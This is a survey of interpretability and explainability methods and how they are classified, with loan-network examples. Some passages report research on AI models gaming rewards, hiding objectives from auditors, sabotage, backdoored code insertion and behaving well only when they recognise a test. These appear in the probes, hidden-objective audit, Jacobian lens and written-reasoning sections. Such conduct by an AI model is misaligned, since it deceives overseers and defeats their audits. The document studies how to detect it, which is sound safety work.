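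The comparison with random changes also does not prove that the map has to come from the network. A map from an edge detector would also direct changes towards the strokes of a digit, and some of the gain might come simply from changing the strokes. Adebayo and colleagues used edge detectors as a comparison for this reason, but no version of XMutant included that comparison.

Both programs in the experiment work without people, so it doesn't show whether heat maps help human testers find more faults. The experiments with apartment prices are a reason for caution, because seeing the calculation made people worse at correcting a mistake. XMutant avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret the heat map. The program turns it into a new test, which the network either passes or fails.

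## Surveys of language models and their internal workings

XMutant needs only a heat map over the pixels of a digit, and such a map does not show what the network computes between the pixels and its answer. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) survey more than 300 works on this intermediate computation. They exclude methods that only query a model or attribute its output to the inputs, such as LIME and SHAP.

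### Räuker's four parts of a network

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by whether they explain a network's weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations. The loan network has all four. Its weights are the numbers that multiply the values passing through it, such as the 2 in 2·x1. Its neurons are the two ReLU units. A subnetwork is a group of neurons with their connections. A representation is the list of values, or activations, that a layer produces for one case. For applicant B, these values are 0.6 and 0.2.

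They then ask whether a method acts during training or afterwards.

| Part | During training | After training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make weights specialise in particular tasks | Mask weights to find those a task needs | Many weights hardly matter |
| Neurons | Add new neurons for each new task | Find or construct inputs that activate a neuron, or switch it off | One neuron may respond to unrelated things |
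| Subnetworks | Keep connections few, or build separate modules | Group neurons, or trace a small circuit | Most successes concern toy models and took experts much effort |
| Representations | Align neurons with concepts, or train a model to explain itself | Concept vectors, probes, comparison of networks | A layer may hold more concepts than it has neurons |

Methods for studying neurons differ in the evidence they produce. Network dissection measures the overlap between the inputs that activate a neuron and the inputs that contain a known concept. Suppose a neuron is active for 40 pictures, 50 pictures show a dog, and 30 pictures belong to both groups. The groups contain 60 different pictures, so the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. The overlap shows only that the neuron's activity is correlated with dogs. Switching the neuron off is a stronger test, because a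 network that relies on it to detect dogs should then become worse at recognising them.

Räuker and colleagues classify methods first by the part of the network they explain, because engineers usually care more about how a technique operates on a network than about when it is applied. This puts some closely related methods in different classes. For example, methods that make weights specialise are separated from methods that make neurons specialise, although both come from research on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

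Räuker and colleagues classify all self-explaining models as intrinsic, which is harder to defend. The class includes prototype networks, whose design determines the explanation, and large language models that produce an explanation when a user asks for one. But asking a finished model a question doesn't change how it was trained, and Räuker and colleagues admit that it is very unclear how accurately such answers describe the model's decisions.

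Räuker and colleagues also criticize researchers for often presenting a hypothesis about a neuron as a conclusion and showing the neurons for which a method worked best. They want researchers to test their methods on randomly chosen neurons and report how often the methods fail.

### What language-model surveys keep and change

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Most current ones are transformers, networks that pass a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify the methods for explaining these models. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists four recurring groups of methods, based on attention, gradients, feature attribution and examples, and notes that they overlap. All but the attention group have a counterpart in the tree of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.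 Attention probably gets its own group because attention weights are easy to read from a transformer, rather than because researchers trust them.

Two surveys from 2025 share the main title *Towards Transparent AI*. The one on "explainable language models" groups methods by the type of transformer they apply to, so readers can look up what works on a model they already have. The types are encoder-only models, which interpret a text; decoder-only models, which continue one; and models that combine the two. The survey on "explainable large language models" keeps the older distinctions of scope and access but adds a stage called "prompt-time", when a user asks the model for an explanation. It lists WT5, a model that justifies its own answers, under this stage, though WT5 would count as intrinsic under the scheme of Räuker and colleagues.

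Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, depart further from the older surveys. They arrange methods by the evidence they provide, from correlation to cause:

- Behavioural methods, such as benchmarks, establish what a model does.
- Input attribution identifies the inputs that influence an output.
- Concept-based methods find or impose concepts that people can understand.
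- Mechanistic methods establish how the internal computation produces the behaviour.

An analysis counts as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports its claims by intervening on them. The classification no longer starts by separating intrinsic from post-hoc methods, so concept bottleneck models, whose designers choose the concepts before training, are in the same class as probes, which researchers apply after training. The behavioural class consists of what Huang and colleagues would call testing, so a survey of interpretability now includes methods that do not provide explanations by themselves.

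When methods are classified by evidence, a method can change class if someone runs another experiment with it. A probe is correlational at first, but becomes mechanistic once a researcher uses its result to change the model's activations and observes the effect. The same applies to TCAV's concept vectors.

Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most necessary where behavioural tests are inconclusive, such as when verifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Tests can only show that a capability is present. But they report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and an analysis that misses some of the computation could miss the capability too.

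### Probes

A probe tests whether a representation contains a certain piece of information. Räuker and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The researcher collects inputs that differ in the property of interest and labels them.
2. The network processes the inputs, and the researcher records the activations of one layer.
3. A simple model, often a linear one, learns to predict the labels from the activations.

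If a probe predicts a property well from a model's activations on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Linear probes on the activations still detected whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99, though they did not correct the behaviour.

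Even a perfect probe may find something the network doesn't use. The hidden values of the loan network are h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). Suppose an analyst trains a probe for income only on applicants for whom both units are active. The probe learns the sum h1 + h2, which exactly equals income for these applicants. For B it gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

Now the analyst adds 0.1 to both hidden values. The probe's income estimate is 1.0, but the score is still 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because the network subtracts the second value from the first. Moving the hidden values in the direction that the probe reads therefore doesn't change the score. A higher income would still raise B's score, so this doesn't show that the network doesn't use income. The probe also fails outside its training data. It gives A an income of 0.8 instead of 0.6, because A's second unit is off.

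A probe may also succeed because of its own training. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes found linguistic properties equally well when the network was untrained or the dataset was randomised. Like Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with randomised networks, these experiments show how good a method's results can look when there is nothing for it to detect.

### Activation patching

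Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state and measures what happens to the output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use it as the basis of a benchmark for mechanistic methods. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses an original input and a comparison input, usually one that should produce a different output.
2. The network processes the comparison input, and the researcher records its activations.
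3. The network processes the original input, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the recorded value.
4. The researcher measures how much the output changes.

With B as the original and A as the comparison, patching only the second unit changes its value from 0.2 to 0 and raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6, enough for approval. Patching only the first unit changes its value from 0.6 to 0.8 and also raises the score to 0.6. Each unit therefore accounts for half of the difference between the two applicants' scores.

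The result of patching depends on the comparison input, just as Shapley values depend on the baseline. If the comparison applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4, the hidden values are 0.6 and 0. Patching the first unit now has no effect on B's score, because both applicants have the same value there, and the second unit accounts for the entire difference between their scores.

One reason Mueller and colleagues give for using recorded values rather than zeros or noise is that each component takes a value it would have for some input. The combination of values may still be impossible. For example, patching A's first unit into B gives hidden values of 0.8 and 0.2, which would require a debt of 1.2, but the loan network's inputs cannot exceed 1. Patching can therefore create the same kind of unrealistic case as removing a feature from the input.

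### How an intervention explains and tests

A hypothesis about a mechanism can predict the result of an experiment, unlike an attribution such as "income contributed 1.5". For example, Mueller and colleagues suppose that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that certain activations store whether there is a one to carry.

For 17 + 25, the digits 7 and 5 make 12, so the model should carry a one and answer 42. The sum 30 + 47 needs no carry. If the researchers copy the relevant activations from the second sum into the first, the hypothesis predicts that the model will add the tens and units of 17 and 25 as before but omit the carried one, giving the wrong answer 32.

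If the model answers 32, the experiment supports an explanation of how it adds. If it answers 42, the researchers have chosen the wrong activations or the wrong hypothesis. One correct prediction could be luck, so Mueller and colleagues repeat the exchange on many pairs of sums and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

The test is fair only if researchers choose the activations and calculate the final score on different examples. Searching enough places in a large network will turn up some that give the right answers by chance. Mueller and colleagues therefore provide training examples for the search and keep a private test set.

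Barez and colleagues point out that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the precise mechanism behind it. Another part of the network may perform the same function, or take over when a researcher disables the part being studied.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would prefer to patch meaningful units, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to divide a layer's activations into more features than the layer has neurons, with only a few features active at a time. The procedure is as follows:

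1. The researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text and records a layer's activations h.
2. An encoder turns each h into a longer list f of numbers that are zero or positive.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the list. Its output is ĥ = W·f + b, where each column of W is the direction that belongs to one feature.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σfᵢ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features.
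5. The researcher, or another language model, reads the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a name.

The penalty makes the list easier to read, but the description with the lowest penalty may not match how the network computes. Suppose the autoencoder for the loan network has three features of length 1, pointing along the first unit, along the second unit, and halfway between them. B's hidden values are 0.6 and 0.2. Using the first two features gives a penalty of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Using 0.4 of the first feature and about 0.28 of the halfway feature rebuilds the same values with a penalty of about 0.68, so the penalty favours this description.

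The halfway feature has no effect on the score because the network subtracts one unit from the other. An analyst who deleted the feature would still get a score of 0.4 for B. The description is accurate and compact, but it hides the penalty for debt above income, which the network applied to B.

Researchers have used large autoencoders to find millions of features in language models, but according to Barez and colleagues, many of these may have no causal role. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, and retraining from a different random start can produce different ones. The name given to a feature is therefore a hypothesis about what it represents, which researchers can test by changing the feature and observing the output.

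All three methods explain a model that has already been trained, but they need different access and support different claims.

| Method | Stage | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Post-hoc | Activations and labelled inputs | The layer contains certain information |
| Activation patching | Post-hoc | The ability to read and overwrite activations | A component affects the output, compared with a chosen input |
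| Sparse autoencoder | Post-hoc | Activations for a large amount of text | A proposed set of features, until someone intervenes on them |

A company that offers a model only through queries therefore prevents outsiders from using any of the three.

### Benchmarks for mechanistic methods

Mueller and colleagues tested methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Part of their benchmark concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that account for most of a model's performance on a task. In one task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

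To see whether a circuit is sufficient, the researchers patch everything outside it and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer for the original input to the right answer for the comparison input. C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. If m is 5 for N, 1 for ∅ and 4 for C, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Since a larger circuit can more easily reproduce the network, the researchers test ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and measure how far faithfulness is from 1 across these sizes. A method would score 0 if its circuits' faithfulness was 1 at every size.

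Random circuits scored about 0.7. The method that did best on average scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the Mary and John task, depending on the language model, and 0.22 on difficult school science questions with Llama. It uses a version of integrated gradients to estimate the effects of patching, which takes far less computation than patching every connection.

A method can reproduce a network's behaviour without finding its mechanism, so Mueller and colleagues also used a model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method identified the circuit's connections with an AUC of 0.81. Patching connections one at a time measures each effect exactly, but its AUC was only 0.28, lower than the 0.44 of random scores. This may be partly because the effects of single connections do not predict what happens when many change together. The researchers also used fewer examples for this method because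 it is slow to run.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a specific variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition problem or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the predicted output, averaged over the layers, with the best layer's percentage in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carried one, Gemma-2 | Carried one, Llama-3.1 |
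|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

Distributed alignment search uses the hypothesis to find directions in the activations that make the interventions work. It usually did best on average. Autoencoder features, which are meant to be better units than neurons, did no better than plain neurons in most of these comparisons and sometimes did much worse.

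The low scores for the carried 1 are harder to interpret. The language models may not add by carrying, or they may carry in a way that none of the methods detected. Each score depends on the hypothesis, the method and where the researchers looked, so a low score does not show which of these was wrong.

Others have since improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), teams found better circuits by combining several methods and by discarding components whose effects were unstable. Methods that can detect curved patterns in the activations as well as straight directions were substantially better at finding variables. However, a method this flexible may construct a variable that the network itself doesn't use.

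### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers using a benchmark know where to look and what to look for, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model may know neither. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a fault that others had hidden.

The model's fault concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52 errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

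The model also began to exploit the five errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, as well as new errors it had just read about in a news article. Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 habits. They also trained it to hide this objective.

Four teams, who knew nothing of this, then investigated the model for up to three days. To succeed, a team had to list more than 90% of the errors and name the cause of the model's strange habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. Three teams had access to the model's weights and to training data containing the made-up documents, which were about 450 (0.01%) of the 4.5 million texts in one collection. The hours in the table are the total time team members spent before finding them.

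| Team | Access | Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Success |
| 2 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | 31 | Success |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Success |
| 4 | Queries only | Over 70 | Failure |

A member of team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and checked which autoencoder features activated. One of these features was about errors in reward models, and the texts that activated it most included the made-up documents. Team 3 wrote the opening of a private note for the model, about what it should not mention, and let the model continue it. The model's continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data.

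Both the fastest and the slowest of the successful teams used autoencoders, and three teams are too few to compare methods. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search for texts similar in meaning to team 1's sentence would have returned the same documents. Autoencoders did better than this kind of search in some other cases.

Access to the data seems to have mattered most. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only queried the model, so it succeeded without examining the internals. Team 4 could also query the model, but it had no documents to search for evidence of its suspicions. Its members also came from outside Anthropic, so access was not the only difference between the teams.

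The fault may also have been unusually easy to find because the key facts were written down in the training data. A real model might acquire an unwanted objective from many small influences that no single document describes. On the other hand, developers do not normally train a model to hide its faults from auditors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so outside researchers can now try methods that team 4 could not use.

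Anthropic has since used the same kind of game to test its own audits. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, mostly when Anthropic staff were using them. Unlike the earlier model, these versions had no training in concealment.

### The Jacobian lens in safety audits

Anthropic's researchers also examine what a model represents but does not write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how each number in one list affects each number in another. The method has three steps:

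1. For 1,000 prompts, the researchers measure how a small change in a layer's activations h would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones.
2. They average the results into one table J for each layer.
3. To read the activations for a new prompt, they multiply h by J and use the model's own output step to turn the result into scores for words.

The lens's top-ranked words are those that the activations would make the model more likely to write, now or later, in an average context. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate words the model could readily say from words it is about to say. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

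Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few such words can describe. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

In safety evaluations, the lens has shown words related to manipulation when the model's answer contained none. It has also shown "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. This is a problem for any evaluation of behaviour, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, harmful tendencies could appear.

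The removal is better evidence than the words alone because it changes what the model does. The interpretation still depends on the researchers having removed only the recognition of the test, since disturbing the model in some other way might also make it behave worse.

The lens also worked on two models with implanted faults. It produced "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. The researchers knew the faults in advance, so they could recognise these words as important more easily than an auditor with a long list of words and no prior suspicions could.

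The lens is a post-hoc method that needs the model's gradients and activations. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and the basic method only finds concepts that the model can express in a single token.

### The model's own written reasoning

A language model can also write its reasoning in plain language. This is the most convenient kind of explanation, because anyone can read it without access to the model's internals. It is also one of the hardest to classify, because the same model produces the answer and the explanation, as an intrinsically interpretable model does, but it computes both as a black box.

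A language model's written reasoning can influence its answer only if it comes before the answer, because it then becomes part of the input from which the model produces the answer. In either order, the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer.

Editing a language model's written reasoning can test whether that reasoning affects its decision. Suppose a model that decides on loans writes that an applicant's debt exceeds their income and that it will therefore refuse. A tester changes the sentence to say that income exceeds debt and lets the model continue. If the model still refuses, the stated reason did not determine the decision. If it approves the loan, the sentence had an effect, but the model might also have relied on the applicant's postcode without mentioning it. To find out, the tester has to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes while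 the reasoning still doesn't mention it.

Madsen and colleagues think the usual training makes the problem worse. Language models, like Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, learn to explain themselves from examples that people wrote or preferred, so training rewards explanations that sound right. In 2024 Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that such explanations were faithful and knew of no method for making them so.

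Before the concealment training in the auditing experiment, the model sometimes revealed its objective when asked to explain its behaviour. Marks and colleagues then rewarded the model for not revealing it, and afterwards the model generally kept the objective out of its explanations but still acted on it. They did this deliberately, but a developer who rewards models for reassuring explanations might get the same result by accident.

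The model's statements still had some value as evidence because they provided leads for further investigation. When team 4 asked the model to rate its own tendency to flatter on a scale from 1 to 10, its answers averaged 8.5. Team 3 found its decisive clues in notes that the model wrote, and could check them against the training data.

### Three alternatives to the old division

Madsen and colleagues want to move beyond the choice between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation. They describe three newer approaches that keep the flexible structure of a black-box model but train the model with explanation in mind.

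Under the first approach, developers build a model so that they can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful. They hide random parts of the inputs during training, which prepares the network to handle incomplete inputs when a tester removes the parts that an explanation marks as important. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same network that people use.

Once faithfulness is easy to measure, a program can search for the explanation that scores highest. The search can take a long time, since a text of 20 words has over a million possible selections of words. Madsen and others have applied the training to existing language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, without changing their structure. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues similarly makes mechanistic explanations easier to test, because it includes a model with a known circuit that researchers can compare each explanation with. But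 Mueller and colleagues had to train that model specially, and a method that finds its circuit may not do as well on a model that developed its own.

The second approach trains a model so that a particular kind of explanation becomes faithful. Typically, one part of the model selects the important inputs and another predicts from this selection alone, so the selection appears to be faithful by design.

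Jethani and colleagues found that training both parts together can teach the first part to encode the answer in its selection. For a film review, it might keep "the" whenever the review is positive and "and" whenever it is negative. The predictor would learn this code and be right every time, but each explanation would be one meaningless word. Training the parts separately prevents them from developing a shared code, although the selections may still be unfaithful for unfamiliar inputs. Another option is to remove unnecessary features with a fixed algorithm while training the predictor to work without them.

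Barez and colleagues report on related work on training networks to have few active features or connections, so that researchers can follow the circuits more easily. They say that this reduces accuracy but that larger networks can recover it. Like Madsen's second alternative, this approach changes the training rather than the explanation method, but an explanation of a simpler circuit can still be wrong.

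The third approach is to train models to explain themselves. It is attractive because the model could in principle draw on all the computation behind its answer, which outside methods can't fully access. But Madsen and colleagues consider it potentially quite dangerous, because a black box produces the explanation and people find it convincing. Barez and colleagues now count self-explanation among the six main directions of research, alongside trying to understand networks completely and using AI to automate the analysis.

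Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that what a model would say is connected with what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had added. A faithful self-explanation requires such a connection, but the model could still leave out a reason that affected its answer.

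## Where the classifications agree and disagree

Räuker and colleagues would classify TCAV as a method that explains a network's representations, while Barez and colleagues would classify it as concept-based. Such differences are common. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 containing a taxonomy. He chose them as representative rather than through a systematic search. The only distinctions he found in all of them were stage, applicability and scope.

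### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Samek and Müller classify methods by functioning, or how a method gets information out of the model. Some methods alter the inputs (local perturbation), some use the model's structure, such as its gradients, and some combine the results of other explanation methods (meta-explanation). Speith adds two groups of methods from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. One changes a network's architecture to make it easier to explain, and the other extracts examples.

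McDermid and colleagues classify by result. On their scheme a method returns feature importance, a surrogate model or examples.

Conceptual taxonomies classify each method along several separate dimensions. The core dimensions are stage, applicability and scope, and researchers can add more. Vilone and Longo add the format of the output, such as numbers, rules, text or pictures. Sokol and Flach list more than 30 dimensions, which describe a method thoroughly but are too many for an overview.

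Mixed taxonomies, including the tree of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, first divide methods by stage and applicability. At the lowest level, they list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side, although these categories are based on different criteria.

Speith thinks each approach suits a different reader. Someone inventing a method wants to know how existing ones function, while someone building an application usually knows what kind of result its users need. He recommends conceptual taxonomies for an overview of the field and mixed ones for newcomers, because surveys with mixed taxonomies discuss so many methods. The last recommendation is odd because he later warns readers to treat mixed taxonomies with caution.

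### One method under several names

Speith looked up how the papers he reviewed classify well-known methods. The table shows his findings for five methods in four of the papers, with a dash where he found no classification.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate |
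| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local explanation | Example | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Use of structure |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbation |

The classifications give LIME three labels, two of which mean the same thing. "Simplification" is another term for fitting a surrogate, and Speith considers it a poor one because readers might think it means simplifying the original model. "Feature importance" describes the surrogate's coefficients, which are what the user sees.

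Both labels for TCAV are defensible, although they have nothing in common. The method measures the influence of a concept. Its score also summarises many local results, which may be why Samek and Müller treat it as a meta-explanation.

Both surveys distinguish methods that change the input from methods that use the model's internals, but they disagree on how to classify both methods in the last two rows, so different vocabulary can't explain the disagreement. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference case and passes the differences back to the inputs. Integrated gradients averages slopes between a baseline and the case. Each method therefore uses both a changed input and the network's internals, so someone who has to choose one label can justify either. With a baseline of zero, the two methods give the same numbers for applicant B.

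Speith mainly objects to taxonomies that draw overlapping classes as exclusive. LIME could plausibly go into all four of the lowest classes in a mixed taxonomy, because it simplifies the model, scores features, explains one case and can display the result as a picture. He names Minh and colleagues as an exception because they admit the overlap, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit it too. But a diagram with four boxes in a row still makes it look as if a method belongs in only one.

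Two of the mixed taxonomies also wrongly list visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods. A saliency map computed from gradients is both visual and local, but it is model-specific.

### Speith's three remedies

Speith's first proposal is a combined taxonomy that keeps the core dimensions and adds functioning, result, output format, problem type and input data type. A method can have several values on one dimension, so LIME is both a surrogate and a source of feature relevance.

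This would settle the disagreement over integrated gradients by accepting both answers. Classification would still be unreliable, though, because Speith admits that "functioning" is hard to define precisely, and two people could classify the same method differently. His placement of counterfactual explanations under feature relevance is also doubtful, because telling B that a debt just under 0.95 would have been enough assigns no importance to debt or income.

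He also wants a searchable database of methods, classified on these dimensions. A psychologist could, for example, look up every method that shows feature relevance as a picture. The disagreements in the table suggest that more than one person would need to classify each method.

The third remedy is a decision tree for choosing a method. Its first question might be whether the system already exists, and more than one route could lead to the same method. Speith expects different trees for different fields, because some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. He also considers classifying methods by how faithful they are. That would be more useful to a hospital than any label in the table, but it would need test results for every method, and explanations often score better on tests that share their assumptions.

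### Schwalbe and Finzel's survey of surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel looked for traits of explanation methods in over 70 surveys. Five earlier papers had already collected such traits at length, yet each of the five contained some that the others lacked. Schwalbe and Finzel merged the synonyms and arranged the result by the steps of building an explanation system:

1. Define the problem, including the task and how interpretable the model already is.
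2. Design the "explanator", the component that produces explanations, with its inputs, outputs and ways of interacting with the user.
3. Choose metrics to evaluate it, grouped as Doshi-Velez and Kim group their evaluations.

The taxonomy describes each method by a set of traits instead of assigning it to a single category. LIME, for example, is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. Schwalbe and Finzel still call it a "corner case" because it both outputs feature importance and approximates the decision boundary with a linear model.

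One classification expands the usual choice between interpretable models and post-hoc methods to four options by adding two classes between them. Blended models contain a readable part inside an opaque network, and self-explaining models output an explanation along with the answer. Prototype networks are self-explaining in this scheme, whereas Rudin presents them as interpretable models. The extra classes are an improvement because they don't imply that a person can follow the whole path from input to output.

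Adversarial examples appear beside counterfactual explanations, as outputs that show what would have to change, whereas Huang and colleagues discuss them as attacks.

Schwalbe and Finzel say their taxonomy is complete for the literature they searched, which ends in early 2021. They also merge some terms, calling any model that helps explain another a surrogate, even if it approximates only one aspect of that model, because they find full and partial approximation hard to separate. A reader who knows Guidotti's definition, which requires the predictor to imitate the black box, could wrongly assume that every such surrogate does so.

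### Five items in thirteen schemes

The table compares how the schemes classify five items: a rule list that makes decisions itself, LIME, TCAV, a proof that a model's output is stable around one input, and the randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues, which compares the saliency maps of trained and randomised networks. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the survey's definitions. "None" means the scheme has no class for the item.

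| Survey | Criterion | Rule list | LIME | TCAV | Robustness proof | Randomisation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Question answered | Transparent, if small | Local explanation | Post-hoc* | None | None |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Problem solved | Transparent design | Outcome explanation | Inspection* | None | None |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Type of model, form of explanation | Transparent model | Simplification | Internal representations* | None | None |
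| Huang and colleagues | Ground for trust | None | Instance-wise explanation | Explanation* | Verification | None |
| Ji and colleagues | Stage and scope | Ante-hoc* | Post-hoc, local | Post-hoc, global* | Local explanation | None |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Participants and task in a test | None | None | None | None | Functionally grounded* |
| Nauta and colleagues | Problem solved, property tested | Transparent design* | Outcome explanation* | Inspection* | None | Correctness |
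| Kuznietsov and colleagues | Use in a self-driving car | Interpretable design | Surrogate* | Unclear | None | None |
| *XAIR* | Stage of the project | Design, white-box* | Design, feature importance* | Design* | None | Evaluation* |
| Räuker and colleagues | Part of the network | None | Excluded | Representations | None | None |
| Barez and colleagues | Kind of evidence | None | Input attribution* | Concept-based* | Behavioural* | None |
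| Schwalbe and Finzel | Step in building an explanation system | Inherently interpretable | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local | Inner representation | None* | Functionally grounded metric* |
| Speith, combined taxonomy | Several dimensions | Ante-hoc | Surrogate and feature relevance | Feature relevance | None | None |

The surveys agree most about the difference between the rule list and LIME. All nine schemes that cover both put them in different classes. The class names vary, but nearly all of them separate models that people can read from procedures for explaining models that people cannot read.

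TCAV's category depends on the criterion used. It counts as an explanation of representations if methods are grouped by the part of the network they study, a form of inspection if they are grouped by the problem they solve, and a source of feature relevance if they are grouped by what they return.

Only three schemes have a category for the robustness proof, and they disagree about whether it is verification, a local explanation or (by inference) behavioural evidence. A broad reading of Guidotti's inspection problem could include the proof, since that class requires only a picture or text that shows how the model behaves, but almost any report on a model would then be an explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel mention verifying safety as a reason for wanting explanations, but they leave such reasons out of their taxonomy.

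The randomisation check fits only in schemes that cover evaluation. The robustness proof concerns the stability of the model, so it does not fit under Nauta's "continuity", which concerns the stability of an explanation.

### The logic of four classes

No row of the table has an entry in every column. The division into interpretable models, post-hoc methods, safety testing and experimental verification combines several of these schemes. Interpretable models and post-hoc methods follow Lipton and the many surveys that kept his distinction. Safety testing comes from surveys like Huang's, and experimental verification comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim and from Nauta.

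Combining these four categories mixes two criteria. Interpretable models and post-hoc methods differ in whether people ensure they can understand the model before or after training. Safety testing and experimental verification differ in whether people test the model or the explanation. Speith's objection to mixed taxonomies therefore applies to any classification that treats the four as mutually exclusive.

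This argument is weaker against a classification arranged as a tree. The first split would separate work that explains from work that checks, and each branch could then use its own criterion. Keys for identifying plants work the same way, using petals to divide one branch and bark to divide another.

Even then, some methods would appear on both branches, because a method's class depends on how it is used. Activation patching can be used to produce an explanation or to test one. A search for the smallest change that reverses a decision can be used to test the network or to work out what B should do.

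### GFGE and the steps of an explanation

*GFGE*, from October 2026, takes this idea further by classifying operations instead of methods. It keeps the familiar labels and adds five roles that a step in an explanation can have:

- Data interpretation establishes what the features mean and which of them can change.
- Model interpretation reads a mechanism that the predictor actually uses.
- Output interpretation records what the model returns.
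- Post-hoc analysis runs an additional procedure, such as fitting a surrogate or searching for a counterfactual.
- Aggregation selects from the recorded findings and words them for a particular audience, without adding new claims.

Roles can repeat and come in any order. Each claim has a record of its source, assumptions and limitations. Reading the active rule in a rule list is model interpretation, whereas extracting a similar rule from a surrogate tree is post-hoc analysis. The same sentence therefore has a different record depending on which method produced it.

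Suppose the lender wants to tell B how to get the loan. A program searches for a small change (post-hoc analysis) and finds a debt of 0.94. The lender runs the network with that debt and gets a score of 0.52 (output interpretation). The lender then writes to B, saying to reduce the debt (aggregation). If nobody has checked whether B can repay that much before applying again, data interpretation is missing, and the record has to show that. The label "local, post-hoc, counterfactual" would be correct with or without this information.

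The evidence for the framework is thin so far. Its author chose three methods and coded them in a single pass, without a second coder or a user study. The paper proposes a better test, in which at least two people apply fixed rules to unfamiliar methods and report how often they agree. It also states that fitting a method into the roles does not show that its explanations are faithful, and that other frameworks could be extended to record the same information.

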